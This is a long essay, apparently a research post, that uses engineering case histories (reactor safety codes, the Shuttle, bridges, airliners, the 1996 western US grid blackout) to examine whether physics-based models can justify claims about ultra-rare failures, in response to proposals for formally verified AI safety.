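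Thus a single observation about heat did what more readings of the same kind could not. The test was easy, though, with one simulated system and a modest step from 2 to 5, which was also in the safe direction. For a weight of a fifth of a unit, the same reasoning implies that the damper would get hotter than in any test and the fitted uncertainty would be too small. Rare failures often lie in that direction because they tend to involve higher loads, temperatures or speeds than the tests did. Oliver and colleagues also acknowledge that their procedure can't detect an unrecognised phenomenon if the available measurements don't respond to it.

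### A one-in-a-billion clamp

All these calculations predict what will happen under given conditions. To predict how often a system will fail, engineers also need to know how often dangerous conditions occur, which they usually have to estimate by assuming a probability distribution.

A steel clamp holds a power line to its tower. The clamp's margin is its strength minus the heaviest load on it in a year, and it fails if the margin drops below zero. Suppose the average margin is 60 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 10. Zero is then six standard deviations below the average. If the margin follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the probability of failure is about one in a billion per year.

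Suppose the engineers got these figures from 50 measurements. The lowest margin in a sample of that size is typically around 38 kilonewtons, so nothing they have seen comes anywhere near failure. For normally distributed data, the relative error in an estimated standard deviation is roughly

1 / √(2(n − 1)),

which for n = 50 is about 10%. If the true standard deviation is 11 instead of 10, failure is only 5.45 standard deviations away and its probability is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 25 times larger. If it is 12, the probability is nearly 300 times larger. An error that would hardly matter for predicting an ordinary year therefore changes the answer by one or two orders of magnitude.

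More data would solve this part of the problem. With 5,000 measurements, the standard deviation is known to about 1%, and an error of that size raises the failure probability by a factor of only 1.4. But the calculation still assumes a bell curve. If the margin instead follows a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but falls away more slowly at the edges, the same average and standard deviation give a failure probability of about one in 3,500 a year, nearly 300,000 times the original figure.

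Fifty measurements are too few to distinguish these distributions reliably. More than half of all samples of 50 from the Student t would contain no value more than three standard deviations from the average, and a sample from the normal distribution would usually contain none either. A thousand measurements would probably be enough, since about 12 should lie that far out under the Student t and about 3 under the normal. But other distributions would also put about 3 that far out. For example, if one clamp in 100,000 has a hidden crack that gives it an even chance of breaking within the year, the failure probability is at least 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 5,000 times the original figure. A sample of a thousand clamps would still have a 99% chance of containing no cracked one.

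To confirm the one-in-a-billion figure without assuming a shape for the distribution, the engineers would need about three billion measurements without a failure, as in any failure count. With fewer, the claim depends on the assumed shape of the tail, the part of the distribution far from the average. Structural engineers have long known this. Maes and Huyse (1995) described engineers' and scientists' unease about choosing probability models for a risk analysis, and noted that the resulting estimates depend critically on the tail. Statisticians can fit a curve to only the most extreme observations, which is better than fitting the middle of the distribution and extrapolating from there. But extending that curve beyond the data still assumes that whatever produced the observed extremes also produces the larger ones.

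### When physics can justify a tail

The central limit theorem, which engineers often cite to defend the normal distribution, describes the middle of the curve. A sum of many independent contributions approaches a bell curve there first, and takes far longer to do so in the tails. For example, the sum of twelve independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, has an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and its graph is hard to distinguish from a bell curve. But the sum can never be less than 0, so the probability of falling more than six standard deviations below the average is zero, while the bell curve gives one in a billion. The bell curve errs on the safe side here by overestimating the risk, but it can just as easily underestimate it if the contributions are lopsided.

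As a general guide, when many independent contributions add up and none is prone to extremes, the normal approximation is accurate in the tail only up to a number of standard deviations well below the sixth root of the number of contributions. Accuracy at six standard deviations therefore requires many more than 6⁶, or about 47,000, contributions. The electrical noise in a warm resistor easily meets this requirement because it comes from the jostling of an enormous number of electrons. Physicists can derive its distribution from the theory of heat, and an engineer can reasonably use the bell curve far beyond anything measured. The strength of a steel clamp depends on a few things, such as the quality of the metal and the size of its worst flaw, so the central limit theorem gives no comparable support.

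Physics can also help by setting a limit. If the line includes a link that gives way at 70 kilonewtons, the load on the clamp can't exceed that in any weather. And if the factory pulls every clamp to 80 kilonewtons and discards those that break, every clamp it ships can hold at least 80, whatever the distribution of strengths was before the test. The engineers then don't have to guess the shape of either tail, but they do need evidence that the link gives way when it should and that clamps don't weaken after the test, for example through rust. These are still questions about rare events, but they concern specific parts that a laboratory can examine, which is easier than working out the shape of a curve where there are no data.

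### Does engineering inherit from fundamental physics at all?

The wire, damper and clamp examples all depend on measurements of those kinds of parts. It is less clear how much the fundamental laws contribute. Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules from which a computer could derive guarantees. A defender of verification replied in the comments on the post that the Standard Model of particle physics, together with general relativity, covers everything in ordinary human experience. Two other readers then argued about what that implies, using the freezing of water as a test case.

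The sceptic relied on the difficulty of predicting ice from particle theory alone. The computation is far too large, so engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors. Models fitted to higher-level measurements are often more accurate than models built up from lower-level theory. Where engineers have no good approximation, they add safety margins to suppress the effects they can't calculate.

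The other reader defended a narrower claim, that an impossibly powerful computer running particle theory would get the freezing point right, by considering each force in turn. Gravity between molecules is far too weak to matter, and the weak nuclear force only causes certain kinds of radioactive decay. The strong nuclear force holds atomic nuclei together. Nobody can yet compute an oxygen nucleus directly from its quarks, but there is good reason to think the theory would produce the nuclei we observe. That leaves the electrical interaction of nuclei, electrons and light. Physicists have tested the theory of this interaction to about one part in a hundred million by measuring the same constant in two very different ways. It is also hard to invent a new force that would affect a glass of water but not show up in precise measurements of single atoms.

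This reader also had evidence that researchers don't adjust the approximations in calculations from basic principles until they get the known answer. For decades, the main method for calculating the electrical properties of semiconductors gave consistently low values for an important quantity, the band gap. Everyone in the field knew about the error, yet it stayed in the published results.

The example is good evidence of honesty, but it also supports the sceptic. The calculation started from a nearly perfect theory, but an approximation made it systematically wrong, and researchers recognised the error by comparing the results with measurements of real semiconductors. Both readers can be right, since one is discussing whether the laws are true and the other where engineers get their numbers. The defender of the narrower claim also said that the sceptic was probably right about formal verification.

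Physics mainly gives engineering models a set of constraints. Energy is conserved in a transformer as exactly as in an atom, so a model that conserves energy can't predict that a line will gain more heat than the current supplies. Somebody still has to measure the resistance of aluminium at 90°C and the strength of a corroded clamp, because the constraints don't determine them.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright questions even whether the laws of physics hold everywhere. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she argues that our evidence for them comes from special arrangements in which a few causes operate steadily without interference from others. She calls an arrangement that produces lawlike behaviour in this way a nomological machine. Examples include a circuit on a laboratory bench and the solar system, where very little disturbs the planets. Her best-known counterexample, taken from the philosopher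 Otto Neurath, is a banknote blowing across a square in Vienna. No physicist can predict where it will land, and Cartwright thinks we have no good reason to assume that the laws of mechanics nevertheless determine where it does.

One reply to Cartwright is that failing to calculate something is weak evidence that the laws have failed. Nobody can predict a lottery machine's output either, but that doesn't suggest the machine breaks the laws of physics. If a physicist could measure the air pressure all over the banknote at some instant, the resulting force would presumably match its acceleration, as it does for a wing in a wind tunnel. It would also be odd for a law of nature to hold only inside a laboratory, since the walls are made of the same matter as everything else. Cartwright could answer that whether the force would match the acceleration is exactly what she is questioning. Still, physicists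 have tested conservation of energy in so many different settings, few of them well shielded, that doubting it in the next one seems excessive.

Her argument is stronger for closures and component models. Engineers deliberately put their equipment in nomological machines. A transformer sits in a sealed tank of oil, which keeps out the water and air that would spoil its insulation, and engineers' equations describe it in that condition. Many rare failures start when the shielding breaks down. If water leaks into the tank, energy is still conserved, but the tested model of a dry transformer no longer applies.

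Proponents of verification could accept much of this, because they want engineers to design new systems so that proofs about them are easy. In Cartwright's terms, they want better nomological machines. A proof about such a system holds only as long as the system's shielding does. For a sealed tank, the evidence that the shielding will hold comes from tests of welds and gaskets.

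## How has the method fared where engineers have relied on it?

A pressurised-water reactor cools its fuel with water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If one of the main pipes broke, most of the water would escape as steam in less than a minute, and emergency pumps would have to refill the reactor before the fuel overheated. No commercial power station has ever had such an accident, called a large-break loss-of-coolant accident, but American regulators have required operators since 1974 to calculate how hot the fuel would get in one. The metal tubes around the fuel, known as cladding, must stay below 1,204°C.

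Operators cannot test a main pipe break in a working nuclear power station, so they rely on simulation programs, called codes, built from conservation laws and laboratory measurements. Nuclear engineers have spent half a century doing roughly what proponents of world models recommend.

### How engineers test a reactor code

The early rules made up for gaps in knowledge with deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For example, operators had to assume that the fuel would produce 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard figure. In one early study, researchers removed a few such assumptions and the calculated peak temperature fell by about 390 degrees. In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to accept realistic calculations, provided that operators also worked out the uncertainty and allowed for it. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988)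 describes a method for this, called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU), and a trial of it on a large break in a Westinghouse reactor.

The analysts first choose one accident, one plant and one version of the code, which nobody may change during the study. A group of experts then ranks the physical phenomena in the accident by their influence on the cladding temperature, because analysing all of them would cost too much. In the trial, the experts picked six, including bypass, in which emergency water flows out through the break without reaching the fuel. The later steps depend on this ranking, because nobody will test the code for a phenomenon that the experts overlooked.

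Developers then compare the code with two kinds of experiment. A separate-effects test isolates one phenomenon, such as the cooling of a hot rod by steam. An integral test uses a scaled-down version of the whole cooling system to show how the phenomena interact. The NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), a manual for the staff who assess these codes, calls for both. Because closure models often hold over a narrower range than the conservation equations, developers must test every model over the entire range of conditions in the accident. They must also compare the code's results with every important measurement, because two errors can cancel and still give the right temperature. The Federal Register (2006) announced this manual together with Regulatory Guide 1.203, which sets out the same approach for developers.

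Most integral test facilities are much smaller than a power station, and size can change the result. For bypass, researchers compared the code with experiments at one-fifteenth, two-fifteenths, one-fifth and full scale. The code predicted too much emergency water reaching the bottom of the vessel in the small experiments, but too little at full scale. Analysts who had only the small tests would have adjusted the code to let less water through, which would have made its full-scale error worse.

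In the last stage, the analysts calculate how much the uncertainties could change the result. Boyack and colleagues varied seven quantities, such as how well heat passes from the fuel to its cladding, and collected 184 peak temperatures from the code. They fitted a smooth surface to these and sampled it 50,000 times. For the late part of the accident, when water is rising around the fuel again, 95% of the sampled peaks were below 724°C. They then added 131 degrees for flaws that the sampling hadn't covered. The largest correction, 89 degrees, was for an error in how the code applied a heat-transfer formula. The final figure was 856°C, almost 350 degrees below the limit.

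The result is reassuring, because the remaining margin is more than twice the correction for all the known flaws. But operators can use up such a margin. Glaeser (2010), in *Uncertainty Analysis Becoming Common Practice in Safety Assessment*, notes that plants come closer to the licensing limits as their owners increase the power. Realistic calculations also give less protection against unforeseen errors than the old pessimistic assumptions did.

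Researchers in Idaho came closest to testing the codes on the real accident. They simulated pipe breaks in the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility, a working reactor about a seventieth as powerful as a large commercial one. In the first tests with the fuel running hot, from 1978, water cooled the fuel earlier than the codes had predicted, so the peak temperatures were lower and the codes' error was on the safe side. Boyack and colleagues caution that results from small facilities don't transfer directly to a full-size plant, and they use such results as supporting evidence.

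### What 59 runs establish

Many later studies skip the smooth surface and run the code itself a small number of times. They use a formula from the statistician Samuel Wilks, published in 1941. For each run, a computer draws the uncertain inputs at random from their assumed distributions. Let T be the temperature that 5% of all possible runs would exceed. Each run then has a 95% chance of staying at or below T, and the chance that 59 runs all do so is

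0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485.

So the hottest of the 59 runs has a better than 95% chance of being above T. With 58 runs, the chance would be just under 95%. Engineers call the hottest result a 95%/95% limit because they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the possible outputs are no higher. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many inputs vary, which makes the method attractive for a code that takes days to run.

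The arithmetic is the same as for a clean record, where 3/59 is about 5%. But the 59 trials are runs of the code, so the mistake in the CSAU trial would have affected all of them. The resulting limit would still have been a valid 95%/95% statement about the faulty code.

The inputs raise a similar problem. According to *Error Sources Considered in the "UMAE Driven" CIAU* (2011), a model of a typical plant can have up to about 100,000 input parameters, of which analysts vary several tens and keep the rest fixed. The analysts also choose the distributions, and Boyack and colleagues used uniform ones because the published experiments gave no reason to prefer any particular shape.

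A 95% standard is modest compared with ultra-reliability. A one-in-a-million limit would take about three million runs, and the result would depend on the tails of distributions that the analysts had largely assumed. Reactor regulators can accept 95% because the accident itself should be very rare, which a separate calculation has to show, and because the containment building provides further protection.

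### Weapons without explosive tests

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in a test in September 1992. The directors of its weapons laboratories still report every year on whether the stockpile would work, and they support their judgement with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU).

In a modern nuclear weapon, the first explosion, called the primary, must release enough energy to set off a second stage. The margin M is the energy the primary is expected to release minus the minimum the second stage needs, and U is the combined uncertainty in those two figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary is expected to release 10 units, the second stage needs 7, and the uncertainty is 1.5. Then M/U = 3/1.5 = 2. The laboratories make similar comparisons for other critical points in the explosion. If a ratio comes close to 1, they can reduce the uncertainty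 with more experiments or increase the margin, for example by replacing the weapon's tritium gas more often.

The evidence comes from simulations, laboratory experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and the records of more than a thousand earlier tests. The National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, evaluated QMU in 2008. It judged the method sound and valuable and encouraged the laboratories to develop it further, but it also found that they applied it in different ways and needed to treat uncertainty more rigorously. Expert judgement still played a large part.

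A high ratio is reassuring only if U includes the errors that matter. In the example, an overlooked effect that reduced the primary's energy by 4 units would leave the second stage short, even though the calculated ratio was 2. The weapons models have an advantage over most proposed world models because scientists exploded the same or very similar designs many times, so the models mainly have to predict the effects of ageing and replacement parts. In 2006, JASON, an independent group of scientists, reviewed the laboratories' work on plutonium ageing and concluded that most types of primary should last at least a century. That evidence concerns one material, which laboratories can study separately. The accuracy of the annual assessments is unknown, because no one has exploded one of the weapons since QMU came into use.

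### How often do reactor cores melt?

The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), published in 1975, estimated how often reactor accidents would happen. Its team, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, listed the events that could start an accident and the equipment or human failures that could make it worse. They took the failure rates of valves, pumps and other parts from industrial records and combined them. If a pipe leaks once in a thousand reactor-years and the emergency pumps fail once in a hundred demands, the two happen together once in 100,000 reactor-years, assuming they have no common cause.

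The team put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an upper limit of about 1 in 3,300. In 1978, a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the general method but criticised the data and the statistics. The group couldn't tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low, but it was certain the stated uncertainty was too small. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979.

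Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The emergency pumps started as designed. The instruments appeared to show too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the flow, and about half the core melted. American power reactors had by then run for fewer than 500 reactor-years. WASH-1400's central estimate put the chance of a core melt in that time at 2.5% at most.

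One accident is weak evidence, however. American reactors have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years without another core melt. The central estimate implies 0.25 core melts in that time, or a 22% chance of at least one, so the American record is compatible with it. Worldwide, reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years by March 2011, for which the estimate implies 0.7 core melts. By then, three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had wholly or partly melted five cores. The upper limit of 1 in 3,300 implies 4.4 core melts, which fits this record well, as one would expect if Lewis's group was right about the uncertainty. But the comparison is imperfect, because WASH-1400 examined two American plants and Chernobyl's reactor had a very different design.

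Researchers have also used near misses to estimate accident rates. In a study for the NRC, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) took incidents at American plants between 1969 and 1979, calculated how likely each had been to lead to severe core damage, and added up the probabilities. Their estimate was between 1.7 and 4.5 severe accidents per thousand reactor-years, at least 34 times WASH-1400's central estimate. The nuclear industry objected that this was far too high, and the later American record supports the objection, at least for plants improved after Three Mile Island. Near misses provide more data than accidents do, but estimating how close each one came to an accident still requires a model.

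WASH-1400 did better at identifying the kinds of accident to expect. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, equipment faults and human errors contributed more to the risk. Three Mile Island involved all of these. The team also argued that most core melts would kill few people or none, and at Three Mile Island the containment building held back nearly all the radioactive material.

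The Fukushima plant was protected against a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that hit it was about 14 metres high. In 2008, the owner's engineers had used a government assessment of where large earthquakes might occur to calculate that waves could reach 15.7 metres. Their model was good enough to serve as a warning, but managers asked for further study and did not strengthen the plant in time.

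### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the Shuttle *Challenger*. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, by management. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

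The Space Shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and *Columbia*. If the chance of losing an orbiter were 1 in 100,000 per flight, as NASA management estimated, the chance of at least two losses would be about one in a million. If it were 1 in 100 per flight, the chance would be 39%. The record therefore rules out management's estimate, though it can't distinguish 1 in 100 from, say, 1 in 50.

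Counting past failures would have given a better estimate than management's. Feynman noted that of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. He thought a mature rocket built with great care might get below 1 in 100. Management's figure of 1 in 100,000 needed strong evidence that the Shuttle's rockets were a thousand times more reliable than that, and he found none.

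Feynman approved of building up confidence from parts. He praised the usual way of developing aircraft engines, in which engineers first test the materials, then components such as bearings, and only then the whole engine. The Shuttle's main engine was instead put together all at once, with comparatively little preliminary study of its materials and components. As a result, when turbine blades cracked, the causes were harder to find and the changes more expensive. He was partly complaining that NASA had skipped the lower levels of the validation pyramid.

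NASA later re-estimated the risk of each shuttle flight using what it had learned over 30 years. The new estimates, published around the time of the last flight in 2011, were roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the final ones. If the first figure is right, the chance of the 24 safe flights before *Challenger* was only 8%. The analysts knew about both accidents when they made these estimates, so agreement with the record doesn't test whether their method could have predicted it. The estimates do show how much of the early risk came from problems that nobody had recognised or taken seriously at the time.

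Engineers have sometimes used the method to identify a kind of danger before it caused an accident. In a 1990 study for NASA, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck analysed the Shuttle's heat-protection tiles, combining data on tile damage with estimates of what would happen if tiles came off. They attributed about a tenth of the total risk to the tiles, and about 85% of that tile risk to 15% of the tiles. They also warned about debris from the external tank's insulation. In 2003, insulation from the tank made a hole in *Columbia*'s wing, though it struck a panel on the leading edge, which the study didn't cover.

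The physics of the *Challenger* accident wasn't mysterious either. Rubber seals in a booster rocket stiffened in the cold and let hot gas through. Hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights, and engineers at the manufacturer recommended against launching in the cold until their managers overruled them. A perfect model of rubber would have strengthened the engineers' case, but the managers could still have overruled them.

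### Buildings and bridges

Structural engineers use undisputed physical laws and have tested steel and concrete for well over a century. If well-tested physics and parts make a model trustworthy on rare failures, the failure rates these engineers calculate should be among the most trustworthy.

The current American design code for highway bridges sets safety factors so that a typical girder has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of meeting a load beyond its strength in 75 years, or about 1 in 320,000 a year. Wesley Cook's 2014 thesis, which Dalrymple and colleagues cite for the modern failure rate of bridges, estimates from collapse records that about 1 in 4,700 American bridges collapses each year. This estimated collapse rate is about 70 times the calculated rate for a girder, even though a bridge can often survive the failure of one girder.

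The two numbers measure different things, though. Water causes more than half of recorded American bridge failures, often when a river washes away the ground under the foundations. Vehicles and ships also hit bridges, and many bridges are older than the code. A girder's strength is therefore a poor guide to how often bridges fall down, even if engineers are right about it.

For buildings, much of the gap between calculated and actual failure rates comes from human error. Matousek and Schneider (1976) examined about 800 cases of structural damage and traced roughly three-quarters of them to mistakes in planning, construction or use. They judged that the next person in the process could have caught about a third of the errors by paying normal attention, and that extra checks could have caught about half. Under the European standard for structural design, target failure probabilities explicitly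 exclude such errors and need not match how often structures actually fail.

In 1981, two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed, killing 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. During construction, each rod was replaced with two shorter ones, so the upper walkway had to carry the lower one, and the load on its connections doubled. Investigators later calculated that even the original connections would have had only about 60% of the strength the building code required. Nobody did the calculation beforehand, although any structural engineer could have.

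This history also bears on the claim that theory made bridges safe. Dalrymple and colleagues cite David McCullough's history of the Brooklyn Bridge, *The Great Bridge*, for the statement that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. McCullough wrote, less precisely, that about forty bridges a year fell in the 1870s, or about one for every four built. If he was comparing each year's collapses with that year's new bridges, many of those that fell could have been older, and the ratio doesn't give the failure rate of new ones. If he meant a quarter of the decade's new bridges, Americans built only about 1,600 bridges in ten years. That is hard to reconcile with Vose's *Bridge Disasters in America* (1887), which also reports at least forty collapses a year but adds that many large firms measured the bridges they had built in miles.

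The modern figure of less than 0.4% per decade is better supported. The top of Cook's range is 222 collapses a year among about 600,000 bridges, or 0.37% per decade. Bridges have very probably become much safer, but the sixtyfold improvement that the two percentages imply is not reliable.

Vose, an engineer, blamed the bridge collapses on dishonest builders, officials who bought the cheapest design, and the absence of inspection, rather than on a lack of theory. He thought a bridge's safety was usually a question of arithmetic, because engineers knew how much an inch of iron could hold and roughly what load would cross it. In one case, county commissioners in New England asked a well-known bridge engineer to supervise a project, then went ahead with the design after he told them it was unsafe.

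The worst railway disaster of the decade, the 1876 bridge collapse at Ashtabula, Ohio, fits his account. The bridge gave way under an express train, and more than 80 people died. The coroner's jury blamed errors in its design, construction and erection, according to Structure magazine. A state legislative committee concluded that a careful examination could have revealed the defects at any time. Better methods already existed, since Squire Whipple had built an iron bridge on scientific principles in 1841, according to Invention & Technology's *The Golden Age Of The Iron Bridge*.

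Theory still deserves some of the credit. An inspector needs it to identify a weak bridge before it falls, and engineers in the 1870s had much to learn about how repeated loads crack metal. But the knowledge Vose described saved lives only where someone had the authority to make builders use it.

### Airliners from the material up

Aircraft manufacturers follow the validation pyramid more completely than almost anyone else. For a carbon-fibre wing, they start by breaking hundreds of small samples, some hot, damp or damaged. They then test joints and stiffened panels, followed by large sections and finally a complete airframe. At each level, they check their calculations against the test results before relying on those calculations at the next level.

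Engineers use the samples to set a design strength for the material. For parts whose failure would bring down the aircraft, they need 95% confidence that at least 99% of the material exceeds this strength. If they assume nothing about the distribution, Wilks's formula gives a minimum of 299 samples, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. They then use the strength of the weakest sample. With fewer samples, they have to assume a shape for the distribution. The rules also require the structure to withstand 1.5 times the highest load expected in service.

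The pyramid has produced very accurate calculations, and the tests at the top have caught the remaining errors. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 until they broke, at 1.54 times the highest expected load. When Airbus did the same with the A380 in 2006, a wing broke at about 1.45 times, 3% short of the requirement, and Airbus strengthened it. In 2009 a test of Boeing's 787 exposed a weakness where the wing joins the body, which tests at the lower levels had missed. Boeing reinforced the joint before the first flight.

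In 2001 the tail fin of an American Airlines Airbus broke off shortly after take-off from New York, and 265 people died. The investigators found that the fin had withstood more than the rules required. The co-pilot had swung the rudder back and forth repeatedly, which put about twice the highest expected load on the fin. The designers had judged the fin's strength correctly, but the loads they assumed didn't allow for what a pilot might do. The investigators also criticised the sensitive rudder controls and the co-pilot's training.

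In 1985 a Japan Airlines 747 lost most of its tail fin after a pressure wall at the rear burst, and 520 people died. Seven years earlier, a repair team had joined part of that wall with a single effective row of rivets where there should have been two. Calculations after the accident put the faulty joint's life at roughly 11,000 flights, close to the 12,318 it lasted. The theory of metal fatigue worked well when applied to the wall as repaired, but the certified model did not include the faulty repair.

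Engineers also had to learn some of the physics from accidents. In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up after 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights, although a test section of the cabin had survived about 18,000 pressurisation cycles. The manufacturer had first tested that section's strength at a much higher pressure, which made the metal around the stress points more resistant to fatigue. The aircraft in service hadn't had this treatment. Modern programmes therefore use separate airframes for strength and fatigue tests.

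The structural record of airliners can't be compared with an official failure probability, because the one-in-a-billion rule applies to systems such as flight controls, while structures have to meet fixed requirements for strength and damage tolerance. Structural failures are rare, but airlines now make more than 30 million flights a year and mechanics regularly inspect the aircraft for cracks, so manufacturers find many errors in their models before anyone dies. This constant correction partly explains the record. Weapons laboratories can't get it from exploding weapons, nor can reactor engineers get it from large pipe breaks.

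## What goes wrong when well-tested parts interact?

Aircraft manufacturers still test the finished wing because accurate models of the parts don't always make an accurate model of the whole. The inheritance argument rests on the assumption that they do, which can fail in two ways.

Suppose a device holds the voltage at a substation at 400 kilovolts. Every ten seconds it measures the error and shifts the voltage back by 1.2 times that amount. If the voltage is 10 kilovolts too high, it will be 2 too low ten seconds later, then 0.4 too high, and the error soon vanishes. If an engineer connects a second, identical device, each lowers the voltage by 12 kilovolts, so it goes from 10 too high to 14 too low, then about 20 too high, then 27 too low. Tests of one device at a time would never show these growing swings. The models of both devices are correct, though, and anyone who joined them would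 find the swings with a few lines of arithmetic.

Suppose also that each device switches itself off above 415 kilovolts, and that its model omits this because the voltage never went that high in the tests. After twenty seconds the swings pass 415 kilovolts and both devices switch off. No calculation with these models could have predicted what happens next. To discover the switch-off, somebody would have had to test a device under conditions that only its neighbour creates.

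The Kansas City walkways collapsed because nobody did a necessary calculation. The grid failures and the swaying bridge described below happened largely because the component models could not represent how the components behaved once neighbouring components disturbed them.

### Spare parts that fail together

Engineers often install two parts where one would be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if each part fails with a probability of at most 1/n, and the failures are independent, both will fail together with a probability of at most 1/n². Two emergency pumps that each fail once in 10,000 demands would then fail together once in 100 million demands.

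The pumps may not be independent, though. A flood could drown both, or a technician could make the same mistake on each. These are common-cause failures, in which several supposedly independent parts fail through one shared cause. The simplest way to allow for them is the beta-factor method, which assumes that a fixed share β of each part's failures comes from causes that disable both. If p is the probability that one part fails, the probability that both do is

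βp + [(1 − β)p]².

With p = 10⁻⁴ and β = 5%, shared causes contribute 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the pair's failure probability and independent failures only 9 × 10⁻⁹. The pair fails about once in 200,000 demands, 500 times as often as the simple multiplication implies. A third pump would hardly help, because in this model the shared causes disable it too. Making each pump ten times more reliable would improve the pair only tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

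β would have to be 0.01% or less for shared causes to contribute no more than the one in a hundred million that engineers get by assuming independence. By the rule for clean records, confirming this would take about 30,000 pump failures with no shared ones. At one failure per 10,000 demands, collecting them would take about 300 million demands. The thousands of tests behind p give no information about β because they test single pumps. β is a closure model, fitted to whatever records exist of parts failing together.

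Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using redundancy, as in self-driving cars that detect objects with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner), or groups of AI models that screen for malicious inputs. They state plainly that the redundant parts must fail independently, but this is hard to achieve. Heavy snow can blind a camera and a lidar at once, and models trained on similar examples probably miss many of the same attacks.

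A world model can handle a shared cause if its builders include it. At Fukushima, the tsunami left only one of 13 emergency diesel generators working. A model that included the height of the water and the position of the generators and their switchgear would have predicted this. A model that treated the generators' failures as independent would have made losing a dozen at once look practically impossible. Reactor risk studies make some allowance for shared causes, but only a model that includes the floodwater could show how many generators a given wave would disable.

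### The western American grid, 1996

Parts can also disturb one another directly. On 10 August 1996, the grid of western North America broke into four pieces and 7.49 million customers lost power. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) compared recordings of the event with simulations. All three worked at the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), which runs much of the grid in the Pacific Northwest.

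The trouble started at 15:42, when a line near Portland carrying 1,300 megawatts sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Its power moved to other lines, some of which carried 15% more than their rated load. Five minutes later, another line sagged into a tree, and at about the same time thirteen generators at the McNary dam began shutting down one after another because their protective equipment malfunctioned. Power surged back and forth between the northern and southern parts of the grid about every four seconds. After 75 seconds, the surges had grown so large that the lines between Oregon and California disconnected.

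Engineers describe such an oscillation by its damping. The swings shrink if the damping is positive, stay the same size if it is zero, and grow if it is negative. Just before the break-up, the damping was −7.6%, so each swing was about 60% larger than the one before.

Kosterev and colleagues first fed the sequence of events into the standard model of the western grid, which the electricity companies had assembled from data on their own equipment. The simulated grid was stable. Its oscillations died away, its voltages did not sag, and its frequency dipped only 60% as far as the real grid's after the McNary generators shut down. In a published discussion of the paper, three engineers from the consultancy Powertech Labs put the standard model's damping at 8.1%, meaning each swing would be about 40% smaller than the last. Instruments had measured almost the same value, 8.4%, on the real grid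 that morning, before it broke up.

To reproduce the event, Kosterev and colleagues had to change how the model represented five kinds of equipment:

- **A direct-current line from Oregon to Los Angeles.** The standard model had one converter at each end and simplified controls, which kept the power constant. The real line had two converters at each end. When the surrounding voltage sagged, some of them reached their limits, and the line began to swing along with the rest of the grid and made the oscillation worse.
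- **The central control that raises output after a loss.** Engineers usually left this out of simulations of fast events. It called for more power from dams far upstream, which put more load on lines that were already strained.
- **Large steam turbines.** In the standard model they increased their output as soon as the frequency fell, but real ones can take minutes.
- **Voltage controls at dams on the lower Columbia River.** Over the five minutes before the McNary shutdowns, these controls and the limits on the generators reduced the support that the dams gave to the voltage.
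- **Customers' equipment.** The model treated demand in the Northwest and Canada as drawing a constant current. It was a hot Saturday, so much of the real demand came from the motors in air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

With these changes the simulation matched the recordings well:

| Stage | Recorded frequency and damping | Simulated frequency and damping |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the oscillation | 0.266 Hz, 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
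| After the dams raised their output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

Engineers had simplified each component in a way that made little difference while its neighbours behaved normally. The direct-current line, for example, does hold its power constant as long as the voltage around it stays up. The laws of electricity were not in question, and the engineers had computed the interaction by joining the component models.

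The good match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kosterev and colleagues changed their model after seeing the recordings. The Powertech engineers got growing oscillations from a different set of changes. They assumed that demand drew constant power, and they left out motors. They concluded that demand and the voltage controls on generators mattered far more than the direct-current line. In their simulation, adjusting the controls at just three power stations in southern California removed the problem. Kosterev and colleagues replied that growing oscillations "can be created in a computer program in different ways", and that the Powertech model of demand had no physical basis. They were probably right about demand on a hot day. Still, two groups of experts matched the same blackout with different models and drew different lessons about preventing another.

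Another discussant, John Hauer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, pointed out that an industry working group had reported nearly all of these modelling faults years earlier, with the possible exception of the direct-current line. The group had also warned that planners were underestimating the risk from this oscillation. Kosterev and colleagues agreed that the industry had approved the group's recommendations but had not carried them out.

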